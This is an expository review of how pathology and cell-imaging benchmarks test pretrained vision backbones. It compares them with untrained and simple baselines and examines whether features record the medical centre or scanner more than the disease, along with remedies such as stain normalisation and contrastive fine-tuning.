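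*Untrained networks* have random weights but otherwise go through the same procedure as the pretrained ones. Svatko and colleagues used ResNets, vision transformers and a minimal network with a single layer of random filters.

*Structure-only* baselines for tissue images use only the positions of the cell nuclei. A segmentation program finds the centre of each nucleus, and the researchers discard the rest of the image, including the stain, the texture and the shape of the nuclei. They then either draw a line from each centre to its five nearest neighbours and give the black-and-white drawing to an image backbone, or give the coordinates to a *graph neural network*, which processes points and the links between them.

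### Retrieving related genes

The first benchmark, RxRx3-core, contains microscope images of cells in which researchers had switched off one of 736 genes. Svatko and colleagues averaged the features of each gene's images and ranked all pairs of genes, about 270,000 in total, by cosine similarity. The score is

recall = (known related pairs in the top 5%) / (all known related pairs)

so guessing gives 0.05. The known pairs come from five biological databases. The table gives the average over the databases, with the standard deviation across three subsets of the images.

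| Features | Recall |
|---|---|
| Pixel statistics | 0.16 ± 0.02 |
| CellProfiler measurements | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| Untrained vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| OpenPhenom, pretrained on Cell Painting | 0.20 ± 0.02 |

Vision transformers trained on photographs scored about the same as untrained ones, and the single random layer was competitive with the best methods compared. OpenPhenom scored 0.15 above chance and the untrained transformer scored 0.14 above, which is about 93% of OpenPhenom's advantage. Eighteen pixel statistics achieved about 73% of that advantage.

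Two models can have equal recall and still find different gene pairs, so Svatko and colleagues also compared the full rankings. Trained and untrained transformers ranked the pairs very similarly, and their rankings also correlated with those of DINOv3 and the single random layer. The models therefore seem to use much the same information.

Recall varied widely between databases. For the smallest untrained transformer, it averaged 0.32 and 0.36 on two databases of protein complexes and 0.24 on a database of protein interactions, but 0.04 and 0.05, no better than guessing, on the two that cover signalling and reaction pathways. So the signal that untrained networks pick up mostly concerns genes whose proteins work closely together.

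The signal can be real even when the floor is high. Switching off an essential gene may kill many cells or dim a stain, and two genes with this effect may well be related. Valence Labs, a research group at the drug company Recursion that employs one of the study's researchers, notes in a blog post about the study that untrained models can capture similar biological signal to trained ones, even when that signal is significant. But the benchmark gives little evidence that a backbone has learned to detect more than such effects.

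Better features can still raise scores on RxRx3-core. Two large models that Recursion pretrained on its own microscope images, MAE-L/8 and MAE-G/8, reached about 1.5 times the recall of the other pretrained models and the baselines. Their lead is the best evidence on this benchmark that in-domain pretraining helps, but it could come from the images, the amount of data, the size of the models or some combination. Recursion also produced the RxRx3-core images, so the models may have benefited from pretraining on images from the same laboratory. Because the models' weights are private, Svatko and colleagues could test only the features that Recursion had released for this dataset.

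In RxRx3-core, architecture again mattered more than pretraining. ResNets did poorly whether trained or not, and most of the variation in their features lay along two directions. Transformers and pixel statistics spread their variation over more directions and did better. In Hayir and colleagues' results on genes, the untrained ResNet101 scored lowest on one of the two measures and the ImageNet ResNet101 scored second lowest. That order suggests that the ResNet learned something useful from photographs. But if the pattern in RxRx3-core holds there too, an untrained transformer would have given a higher baseline than the untrained ResNet.

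*Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) tested how well features from cell backbones predict conventional cell measurements. Brightness and texture were easy to predict, but shape was not. The backbones may capture shape poorly because of their architecture, or because training doesn't reward learning it. Either way, the result is consistent with the strong performance of baselines that measure little beyond brightness and texture.

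### Recognising drug treatments

Pretraining made a clearer difference in the second benchmark, which uses eight compounds from JUMP-CP, a public Cell Painting collection. Svatko and colleagues combined images from seven laboratories into about 110 feature profiles per compound in each of five subsets. They used each profile as a query and ranked the others by similarity. They then went down the ranking and, at each profile of the same compound as the query, noted the share of profiles so far that matched. The average of these shares, called *average precision*, is high only if the matches come early. With eight compounds, guessing gives about 0.125.

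The single random layer averaged about 0.34, so the floor was again well above guessing. Pretrained backbones did better overall, but the gain varied by compound:

- At least two compounds were close to chance for every model and may have no visible effect on the cells.
- One was about as easy for untrained networks as for pretrained ones.
- Another was reliably recognised only by pretrained models, which suggests that they had learned a subtler feature.

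One compound scored higher than another but improved less over the untrained baselines, so the highest scores did not always reflect the most learning.

A third test used 43 mechanisms of action, each represented by two compounds. It measured how often two related samples resembled each other more than 95% of unrelated pairs do, so random guessing would score 5%.

| Features | Same compound | Same mechanism, different compound |
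|---|---|---|
| Pixel statistics | 22.3% | 10.5% |
| Untrained ResNet152 | 27.3% | 11.6% |
| Untrained single layer | 30.5% | 12.8% |
| Photo-trained ViT-L/16 | 36.8% | 12.3% |
| OpenPhenom | 37.8% | 11.4% |

Pretraining helped match samples of the same compound, but gave no advantage in matching different compounds with the same mechanism. Matching by mechanism is closer to what drug researchers need, since they want to learn how a new compound works. The scores for matching by mechanism are all low and close together, so their order means little.

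An earlier workshop version of *Deep Learning for BioImaging* claimed that leading methods perform about as well as the baselines. The later version limits this claim to "a considerable subset of evaluation settings", which fits these mixed results better.

### Predicting gene expression from tissue

Learned features contributed more to scores on tissue images. *Spatial transcriptomics* measures how active each gene is at many small spots across a tissue slice. In the HEST-1k benchmark, a model predicts the activity of 50 genes at a spot from a stained image of it. Svatko and colleagues froze each backbone, reduced its features to 256 numbers and fitted a linear model. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured activity in patients not used for fitting, averaged over the genes. They also merged neighbouring spots into larger patches, because a single spot often contains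 too few cells for the structure-only baselines.

The table gives the correlation for the best model of each type.

| Tumour | Untrained | Photo-trained | Histology-trained | Cell positions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney (CCRCC) | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Prostate (PRAD) | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Skin (SKCM) | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Colon (COAD) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

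We can use these scores to roughly divide the histology-trained model's score into three parts. If u, p and h are the scores of the untrained, photo-trained and histology-trained models, then the untrained model already reaches u/h of the score, training on photographs adds (p − u)/h, and training on histology adds the remaining (h − p)/h. For kidney, training on photographs added (0.26 − 0.12)/0.37, or 38% of the histology-trained model's score.

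| Tumour | No training | Added by photographs | Added by histology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 32% | 38% | 30% |
| Prostate | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Skin | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Colon | 71% | 8% | 21% |

On three of the four tumours, training on photographs added more than training on histology did. This supports the view that photo-trained features are useful well outside photography, although histology-trained models were best on all four tumours.

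The shares change when researchers square the correlations, as they often do to get the share of variance explained. Squaring the kidney scores raises histology's contribution from 30% to 51% and cuts the untrained share to 11%, though these figures are approximate because the scores are averages over genes. Some of the differences are also uncertain. The untrained kidney score varied by 0.14 across test groups, which is more than the score itself. The colon data come from only two patients, and the 0.03 that photographs added there is smaller than the variation between test groups.

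The three types of model differ in more than their training images. H-Optimus-1, one of the best histology models, is a very large transformer pretrained on more than a million slides, so the share of the score credited to histology pretraining includes any benefit from size and newer training methods. The contribution of photographs can be checked within one architecture. In the transformer ViT-B/16, pretraining on photographs raised the kidney score from 0.10 to 0.22 but lowered the colon score from 0.23 to 0.20. It therefore seems to help on kidney, but there is no clear sign that it helps on colon.

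Models given only cell positions matched the best photo-trained model on colon and nearly matched it on prostate. The colon score of 0.31 came from a graph network trained on artificial point patterns. An even simpler baseline, which used only the number of nuclei in each patch, scored 0.30 on colon and 0.37 on prostate. A photo-trained backbone could therefore reach its colon score just by estimating how crowded the cells are. On kidney, the nucleus count scored only 0.11, so the photo-trained model must use more than crowding to score 0.26.

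Cell arrangement and crowding both vary with the type of tissue, so these baselines don't prove that either drives gene activity. Svatko and colleagues say that a stronger test would compare patches with the same number of cells. The larger model, H-Optimus-1, also doesn't simply add to what cell positions provide. Its correlation exceeded 0.8 on several genes but was not positive on several others that cell positions predicted well.

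### Where in the network the signal appears

Svatko and colleagues also took features from four depths of each network. How the score changes with depth hints at whether a task needs simple or more complex features. On ImageNet, accuracy rose with depth in every pretrained model but not in untrained ones, as expected if recognising objects depends on features built up over many layers.

On RxRx3-core, scores stayed flat or fell with depth. The first layers already provide the information needed for the benchmark, and later layers add nothing or lose some of it. On JUMP-CP, scores for photo-trained backbones levelled off or declined slightly in the last layers, while OpenPhenom's tended to improve with depth, most clearly for certain compounds. Pretraining on cell images therefore seems to have produced useful deep features that pretraining on photographs did not.

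On tissue, however, scores rose with depth for both photo-trained and histology-trained models, and H-Optimus-1 scored highest at its last stage. OpenPhenom's scores also rose with depth, although it was trained on cultured cells. The photo-trained models' results count against the claim that only edges and simple textures carry over from photographs, at least for tissue.

A falling curve is weaker evidence than a rising one. Even if cell images require complex features, the last layers of a photo-trained network may discard details that didn't help with its original training task. A flat curve could therefore mean that the task is simple or that the later layers have specialised in something else. The untrained networks' high scores on RxRx3-core support the first explanation.

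### ImageNet accuracy as a predictor

Researchers often choose a backbone by its accuracy on ImageNet, assuming that better features for photographs are better features in general. Stevens (2025), in *BioBench*, tested this assumption in ecology. The benchmark has nine tasks and 3.1 million images, including pressed plants, camera-trap pictures, drone video and plankton under a microscope. Stevens fitted simple classifiers to the frozen features of 46 models and compared each model's average score with its ImageNet accuracy.

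ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in the ecology scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 58%. For example, DINOv2 classified 86.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly and BioCLIP 2 only 80.0%, yet both averaged 41.7 on the ecology tasks. AIMv2, another general model, matched DINOv2 on ImageNet but averaged 36.9 on the ecology tasks.

The correlation between the two rankings was 0.55 across all models and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens concludes that ImageNet is least useful for choosing between the best models. That may be true, but restricting the comparison to similar models lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. The confidence intervals, 0.45 to 0.64 for all models and 0.15 to 0.65 for the better ones, also overlap.

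Stevens also estimates how often the model with the higher ImageNet score in a pair does worse on ecology. The estimate is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation, which gives about 22% for all models and 30% for the better ones. This formula is exact for a different measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, but Stevens used Spearman's ρ. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the same correlations imply error rates of about 31% and 36%, so ImageNet may be a worse guide than Stevens estimates.

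BioBench lists the score for random guessing on each task, and these scores vary widely. DINOv2 scored 75.2 for predicting fish traits, where guessing gives 47.9, and 51.5 for identifying plants in the Pl@ntNet collection, where guessing gives 0.1. The lower score was therefore much further above chance. On plankton, the leading models from 11 families scored at most 4.2, compared with 2.1 for guessing. But BioBench includes no untrained networks, so its scores can be used to rank backbones but don't show how much any of them gained from pretraining.

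### What a convincing benchmark needs

The most useful addition would be an untrained copy of every backbone, run through the same procedure. A different untrained network can set the floor too low, as the ResNets would have done on RxRx3-core. The same control can test whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary reflects anything the backbone learned. Simple measurements such as pixel statistics and cell counts would also help, because they can help explain an unexpectedly high floor.

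Another useful baseline is a small network trained from random weights on the task's own labels. *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 this way to recognise ten kinds of infrastructure, such as airports and power plants, in satellite images. The network reached a macro F1 of 0.392. No frozen backbone with a linear probe matched that, although DINOv3 came close at 0.376, and fine-tuning raised DINOv3 to 0.579. With 30% of the labels, frozen DINOv3 scored 0.346 and the ResNet-18 scored 0.287. So the number of available labels can affect whether frozen features beat training from scratch. DINOv3 is also far larger than a ResNet-18, and Guthrie and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the benefit of pretraining from that of size.

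A fair comparison of frozen and fine-tuned backbones also requires that the parts added to each be equally powerful. *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (2026), a study of mapping farm fields from satellite images, notes that benchmarks often pair a frozen backbone with only a linear layer but its fine-tuned version with a full decoder. The fine-tuned version may then score higher because of the decoder.

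The scoring method also needs checking. Hayir and colleagues randomly shuffled the treatment labels in a Cell Painting dataset, which removes any real link between images and treatments. The gaps between methods on some widely used clustering scores stayed the same, so those gaps did not reflect biology. Uneven data can also distort a result. In the original RxRx3-core, some genes have about 50 images and others more than 9,000, and a profile averaged over thousands of images is much less noisy than one averaged over 50. Svatko and colleagues therefore used ten images per gene in each subset.

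Choices about how to process the images can matter as much as the backbone. On BRACS, a set of breast-tissue images in seven classes, H-Optimus-1 had a macro F1 of 48.2% with patches 448 pixels wide, below the 57.0% from simple measurements of the nuclei and about level with drawings of cell positions. With patches twice as wide, it reached 75.7%, far ahead of both. Part of the change may come from the sample, since the researchers left out images too small for the larger patches. Still, a benchmark with only one patch size could have ranked H-Optimus-1 either below the nuclear measurements or far above them, depending on the size used.

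Finally, a benchmark needs a realistic ceiling, because few biological tasks allow a perfect score. Svatko and colleagues suggest using repeated experiments, since a model can hardly be expected to predict a result better than a second run of the same experiment does. With a floor and a ceiling, the contribution of pretraining becomes

(pretrained − untrained) / (ceiling − untrained)

which is 0 if pretraining added nothing and 1 if it closed the whole gap. Benchmarks should also report results for individual genes, compounds or classes, since an average can hide the few cases in which a backbone learned something the baselines could not detect.

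## Whether features record the specimen or the way it was imaged

An untrained baseline shows how much of a score comes from learning, but a backbone can learn how a specimen was prepared and imaged instead of learning about the specimen itself. A pathology slide carries traces of the laboratory that cut and stained the tissue and of the scanner that digitised it. If a backbone's features record those traces, a classifier built on those features can score well while relying little on signs of the disease.

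### How a hospital comes to predict a disease

Suppose hospital A contributes 80 malignant and 20 benign slides to a collection, and hospital B contributes 20 malignant and 80 benign. Suppose also that a classifier detects only the hospital, giving all slides from A one score and all slides from B a lower one. In 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of malignant-benign pairs, the malignant slide comes from A and the benign one from B, so the classifier ranks them correctly. In another 32%, both slides come from the same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although the classifier detects no sign of cancer.

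Testing on held-out slides from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because the link between hospital and diagnosis holds there too. If the classifier gives all slides from a third hospital the same score, its AUROC there falls to 0.5. If the two hospitals later swap their proportions of malignant slides, the AUROC falls to 0.2, which is worse than guessing.

The best-known early cases come from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on pooled X-rays from hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. Networks could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Pooling improved performance on new X-rays from the same hospitals but not on X-rays from an outside hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic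 COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied collections in which most positive images came from different sources than most negative images. Anything that distinguished the sources, such as the markers technicians place on an X-ray, therefore also predicted the disease, and the networks were less accurate at other hospitals.

One of pathology's main public archives, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), has the same weakness. It holds slides from more than 140 institutions, and each of its site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code alone identifies the cancer type.

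Self-supervised pretraining on tissue images doesn't obviously prevent features from recording how a slide was stained and scanned. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that this training rewards a network for capturing whatever recurs in the data, and a laboratory's stain recurs on all its slides. Two crops of one slide also share a scanner, so recording the scanner can help a student network match its teacher unless the random colour changes used in training hide the scanner's effect.

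### Ten backbones and five medical centres

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested whether ten pathology backbones, often called foundation models, record the medical centre more strongly than the disease. They took TCGA slides of five cancers, each from a different organ, supplied by five centres. Not every centre supplied every cancer, which left 20 combinations. With ten slides per combination and ten patches per slide, they had 2,000 patches.

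Logistic regressions fitted to frozen features from the backbone Phikon-v2 identified the cancer type of 83.0% of patches and the source centre of 99.3%. With UNI's features, the figures were 71.3% and 95.6%.

Part of this gap arises because the two tasks differ in difficulty. Some patches may not show enough tissue structure to identify the organ, whereas the stain covers every patch. As with race in chest X-rays, being able to tell from the features which centre a patch came from doesn't prove that a classifier for cancer type relies on that information.

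The classification errors are better evidence that the imaging centre affects the result, because patches were typically confused with a different cancer from the same centre. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by their nearest neighbours, so they could identify which neighbours led to each error. They restricted this check to breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied. If the centre had no effect on the features, about one in five of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher for every backbone, and for Phikon-v2 it exceeded 95% among the closest neighbours.

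Backbones that predicted cancer type well also tended to predict well which medical centre an image came from. De Jong and colleagues ask whether the high scores for cancer type depend on features of the centre. Alternatively, backbones that capture finer detail may predict both better.

### Two versions of the robustness index

To compare backbones by a single number, de Jong and colleagues proposed a *robustness index*. For each patch i, find its k nearest neighbours j by cosine similarity. With y for the biological class and c for the centre, the index is

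R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The numerator counts neighbours of the same class and the denominator counts neighbours from the same centre. With k = 50, Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, UNI 0.88 and Virchow2 1.2. Virchow2, which learned from 3.1 million slides, was the only backbone above 1.

Virchow2's score of 1.2 is much closer to an even balance between cancer type and centre than to independence from the centre. Features with no information would score about 1, because two patches picked at random share a cancer type 21% of the time and a centre equally often. Features that sorted patches perfectly by cancer and ignored the centre would score about 4, because a quarter of the neighbours would still share the centre by chance. De Jong and colleagues write that the ratio would approach infinity in this ideal case, but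 that would require features that separate patches from the same centre.

A later benchmark, PathoROB, uses a version that runs from 0 to 1. It ignores neighbours that match the patch on both class and centre, or on neither, since their closeness could be due to either influence. The remaining neighbours are of two kinds. SO counts those of the same class from another centre, and OS counts those of another class from the same centre:

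RI = Σᵢ SOᵢ / Σᵢ (SOᵢ + OSᵢ)

Here are two invented tumour patches from hospital A, each with 20 neighbours.

| Neighbours | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 9 | 16 |
| Tumour, hospital B (SO) | 3 | 1 |
| Normal tissue, hospital A (OS) | 6 | 3 |
| Normal tissue, hospital B | 2 | 0 |
| Ratio form | 12/15 = 0.80 | 17/19 = 0.89 |
| 0-to-1 form | 3/9 = 0.33 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

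The ratio rises from the first patch to the second, while the 0-to-1 form falls. Neighbours that match the patch in both respects add equally to the top and bottom of the ratio, so a large number of them pulls it towards 1 and hides the imbalance among the rest. The two forms still agree on which influence is stronger, because the ratio exceeds 1 and the 0-to-1 form exceeds 0.5 exactly when SO exceeds OS. For a whole dataset, the counts in both forms are summed over all patches before dividing, so the two patches together have an RI of 4/13, or 0.31.

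### PathoROB, and a photo-trained backbone on the same scale

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB and tested 20 backbones on 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, according to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin. None of the backbones was fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Some of the weaker backbones led to serious diagnostic errors in classifiers built on them.

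Grisi and colleagues ran 20 backbones trained on tissue images on three of PathoROB's datasets, with DINOv2-B, which was trained on photographs, as a control. Camelyon contains tumour and normal lymph-node tissue from two centres. The TCGA set covers four cancers from four centres, and Tolkach-ESCA covers six kinds of oesophageal tissue from three. The table gives the 0-to-1 index for some of the backbones.

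| Backbone | Pretraining images | Camelyon | TCGA | Tolkach-ESCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | Tissue | 0.806 | 0.771 | 0.954 |
| CONCH | Tissue, with captions | 0.662 | 0.801 | 0.951 |
| UNI | Tissue | 0.108 | 0.673 | 0.880 |
| Hibou-B | Tissue | 0.057 | 0.600 | 0.774 |
| Phikon-v2 | Tissue | 0.019 | 0.550 | 0.741 |
| DINOv2-B | Photographs | 0.561 | 0.540 | 0.876 |

Features with no information would score about 0.5 on Camelyon and TCGA but about 0.29 on Tolkach-ESCA, because each patch there has five other classes at its own centre and only two other centres for its own class. The high scores on Tolkach-ESCA are therefore further above chance than they look.

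The photo-trained backbone scored higher than 12 of the 20 tissue-trained backbones on Camelyon, 6 on Tolkach-ESCA and 1 on TCGA. Pretraining on tissue evidently doesn't stop features from reflecting which centre an image came from, and it may make them reflect it more strongly.

The fairest comparison for DINOv2-B is Hibou-B, which has the same number of weights and was trained with a similar method, but on over a million slides. In a nearest-neighbour test on Camelyon, Hibou-B's features identified tumours with 97.3% accuracy, against 91.9% for DINOv2-B, and identified the medical centre with 99.9% accuracy, against 91.2%. Hibou-B was also better at both tasks on the other two datasets. It seems to have learned more about both tissue and how laboratories prepare it.

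Still, the control gives little reason to prefer backbones trained on photographs. DINOv2-B was worse at recognising the biological class than all 20 tissue-trained backbones on every dataset, and its TCGA score is close to the score expected from uninformative features. A backbone can have a balanced index because its features record little about either the specimen or the way it was imaged.

More pretraining slides seem to help, though not reliably. Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.692 between the size of the training data and robustness. Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026), in *HERO*, describe a backbone that the diagnostics company Caris Life Sciences pretrained on about 575,000 slides from one laboratory. It averaged 0.892 on PathoROB, while Virchow2, pretrained on 3.1 million slides, averaged 0.861. Li and colleagues conclude that slide count alone did not track robustness.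 However, the other six backbones in their table rank in the same order by robustness as by slide count, from Phikon-v2, with 60,000 slides and a score of 0.469, up to Virchow2.

Grisi and colleagues' larger set has clearer exceptions. Hibou-L learned from over a million slides and scored 0.013 on Camelyon, while H0-mini, trained on about 6,000 slides to imitate a larger backbone, scored 0.741. The content of the slides and the training method must also matter. Li and colleagues, for instance, limited how often common kinds of tissue appeared and randomly varied the strength of each dye, but did not test how much each choice contributed to robustness.

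### Patches that a good average hides

A patch contributes to the 0-to-1 index only if at least one of its k neighbours is of a kind that the index counts. On Camelyon, where k was 11, between 10% and 46% of patches contributed, depending on the tissue-trained backbone. Most patches had only neighbours of the same class from the same centre, which don't count, so the index compared backbones on different and often small subsets of patches. For DINOv2-B, 68% of patches contributed, which is another reason to treat its Camelyon score with care.

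Grisi and colleagues therefore propose a margin for each patch. They search outwards until they have found the five nearest patches of the same class from another centre, at average distance d_SO, and the five nearest of another class from the same centre, at average distance d_OS. The margin is

m = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

and lies between −1 and 1. If d_SO is 0.30 and d_OS is 0.20, then m = −0.10/0.50 = −0.2, and the centre has more influence than the disease on where the patch lies. Dividing by the sum of the distances means that a backbone gains nothing by spreading all its features further apart.

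The table gives results on Camelyon.

| Backbone | Median margin | Patches at or below zero | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 0.05 | 34.5% | −0.18 |
| UNI | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 |
| Hibou-L | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |

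Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median, but CONCH had nearly twice as many patches for which the centre mattered at least as much as the disease. Midnight-12k had a better median than H-optimus-1 but a much worse tail. On all three datasets, every backbone's worst tenth of patches had a negative average. On TCGA, Midnight-12k had by far the best median, 0.40, but its worst tenth averaged −0.21. It was trained only on TCGA slides, which may explain part of its lead.

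Patches with negative margins can still be classified correctly. Hibou-L's features identified tumours on Camelyon with 97.1% accuracy even though almost all its margins were negative. Each tumour patch had many close neighbours that were also tumours from the same centre, and these determined the outcome of the vote. A patch from a centre outside the collection would have no such neighbours, so negative margins are a warning that the features may be less accurate there.

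A much simpler test, which measures how accurately nearest neighbours reveal the centre, predicted the order of whole backbones by median margin almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of −0.94. The margin's main advantage is that it identifies the individual patches at risk, which researchers could then check for a particular tumour type or group of patients. Grisi and colleagues have not yet tested it that way. The margin also needs a label for the nuisance, so it would not detect an unrecorded one, such as a batch of fixative or the detection channel of an astronomical survey.

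### From neighbourhoods to diagnoses

A backbone's neighbourhoods matter in practice only if they affect the classifiers that people build on it. To check whether they do, Grisi and colleagues used a test from PathoROB. They trained linear probes to recognise tissue classes on a series of image sets, which ranged from one where centre and class were unrelated to one where the centre completely determined the class. Every set had the same number of images and the same share from each class and centre. They measured the link between centre and class with *Cramér's V*, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a complete one. The invented collection from hospitals A and B has a V of 0.6.

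They tested every probe on images in which centre and class were unrelated, so a probe that had relied on the centre would lose accuracy. To compare losses fairly, they counted only accuracy above guessing, as Burgert and colleagues did when they suppressed shape, texture and colour. With two classes, guessing gives 50%. A fall from 60% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 79.2% both remove about 17% of the original accuracy, but the first removes all the accuracy above guessing and the second only about 35% of it.

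Backbones with higher median margins lost less performance. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on new combinations of centre and class from the training centres, and 0.64 to 0.85 on images from other centres, where unfamiliar slides cause additional errors. So the features' geometry, measured before training a classifier, is a fairly good predictor of which backbones will encourage shortcuts.

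Pathologists usually need an answer for a whole slide, and combining thousands of patches apparently doesn't average out the information about which centre the slide came from. Grisi and colleagues tested four backbones that summarise entire slides on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres. The centre could be identified from each backbone's features with at least 98.7% accuracy, and only PRISM had a positive median margin. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) trained slide classifiers on features from six patch-level backbones and also found that information about the centre carried through to the slide's diagnosis when centre and diagnosis were correlated in training.

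### Correcting the slide or the features

The easiest remedies leave the backbone unchanged. *Stain normalisation* adjusts a slide's colours to match a reference before the backbone processes it. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) tested one such method, Reinhard normalisation, on Camelyon slides. The classifiers were trained on data in which the site fully determined the class. Several backbones still had an AUROC near zero, which means the classifier ranked nearly every pair of positive and negative examples the wrong way round, as it would if it had learned the site and the test data reversed the link between site and class. Another method, Macenko normalisation, worked better.

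*Batch correction* changes the features instead. Its simplest form subtracts each centre's average feature vector, which works if a centre merely shifts all its patches in one direction. But a centre's average also depends on how much of its material is diseased. In the invented collection, hospital A's average includes 80% of the shift that malignancy causes and hospital B's includes 20%, so after subtraction a malignant slide from A looks less malignant than one from B. If A had supplied all the malignant slides and B all the benign ones, subtraction would erase the difference between the diagnoses.

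ComBat, a widely used method, also adjusts the spread of the features and is designed to preserve biological variation. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* applied it in 48 combinations of backbone, dataset and slide classifier. A score that combines accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of them and rose in 14, for an average drop of 0.63 percentage points. Kömen and colleagues had more success combining stain normalisation with batch correction, which reduced the errors considerably but did not eliminate them. Researchers can also mask the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary that respond to the scanner.

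It is still unclear how much a correction of this kind could achieve. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) plots features of the same tissue imaged on seven scanners. The points from each scanner form a cloud of similar shape, mostly just shifted in position, as if each scanner added a constant to the features. That would favour subtracting the constant, but the plot shows only two dimensions, for 225 patches and one stain.

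Filiot and colleagues nevertheless argue that the backbone itself must change. They tested how well features from each depth of H-optimus-0 matched a patch to the same tissue on another scanner. In the original network, only the last few blocks matched well, while a fine-tuned version reached the same level about eight blocks earlier and ended higher. This shows that fine-tuning altered the network deeply, but not that a shallower correction would have failed.

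### Fine-tuning against stain and scanner

The most direct response to the robustness results is to train the model to remove the signature from its features. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) does this with a method called SPECTRA, which uses PLISM, a public set of thin sections from one block containing 46 human tissue types. The sections were stained in 13 ways and each was scanned on seven scanners, giving 91 versions of nearly the same slide. Software aligned the versions, so each of 16,278 locations has a patch in every version.

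In each training step, SPECTRA takes 900 locations under two conditions, for example two scanners. For a patch from one condition, the backbone has to pick out the same location among the 900 patches from the other. Leaving out some weights, the loss for patch i is

L = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between patch i in one condition and patch j in the other, and τ = 0.07 controls how sharply the loss penalises near misses. All 900 candidates share a stain and a scanner, so recognising either is no help in choosing between them. Only the tissue distinguishes the right answer. The method trains small added matrices with fewer than 5% as many weights as the backbone, and needs no diagnoses.

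The table gives the average PathoROB index over three datasets.

| Backbone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 |

The gains on the PathoROB index range from 0.048 to 0.366. They are somewhat inflated, because SPECTRA's developers also used this index to choose which stage of training to keep. Scores on tests not used for that choice also improved. The average correlation with measured gene activity on HEST rose by 0.002 to 0.017, and the average AUROC on 38 slide-level tasks rose by 0.009 to 0.038. These scores should have fallen if the backbones had simply lost information.

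Some results got worse. On four of the seven backbones, *calibration* declined, meaning the classifier's probabilities matched the actual frequencies less closely. On the TCGA-uniform test, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. On PathoROB's TCGA images, the share of a patch's neighbours with the same class fell slightly for every backbone.

The drops on TCGA could mean that fine-tuning removed information about the site, which would be an improvement, or that it removed real biological detail. TCGA ties sites to cancer types, so a backbone that records the site can score higher there than its tissue features alone would allow. Biological detail may be lost because patches with different stains come from neighbouring sections, which don't contain exactly the same cells. Training a backbone to match them may teach it to ignore small differences that matter. SPECTRA's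 developers say their experiments can't tell these explanations apart. Repeating the TCGA-uniform comparison on a subset in which every site supplies every cancer equally would help, since recording the site would then give no advantage.

Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten backbones using their own method and raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. They report "no observed trade-off", which is true of most of their averages but not of every result. Calibration worsened for five of the ten backbones, and H0-mini did worse overall on a group of patch-level tests. Phikon improved on Camelyon only from 0.011 to 0.244, so a weak backbone can remain weak after fine-tuning. As of September 2026 they had not published the training objective or data, so others cannot check why their results are more favourable than SPECTRA's.

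Their work also suggests that much of the "centre" signature comes from the scanner, at least for one backbone, Phikon-v2. They automatically grouped its features for Camelyon patches from five Dutch hospitals, without using labels. The groups partly matched the hospitals and were unrelated to whether the patch showed cancer. Patches from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cloud, while those from each of the two hospitals with other scanners formed their own. After fine-tuning, which used no data from these five hospitals, the groups largely matched the diagnosis instead of the hospital.

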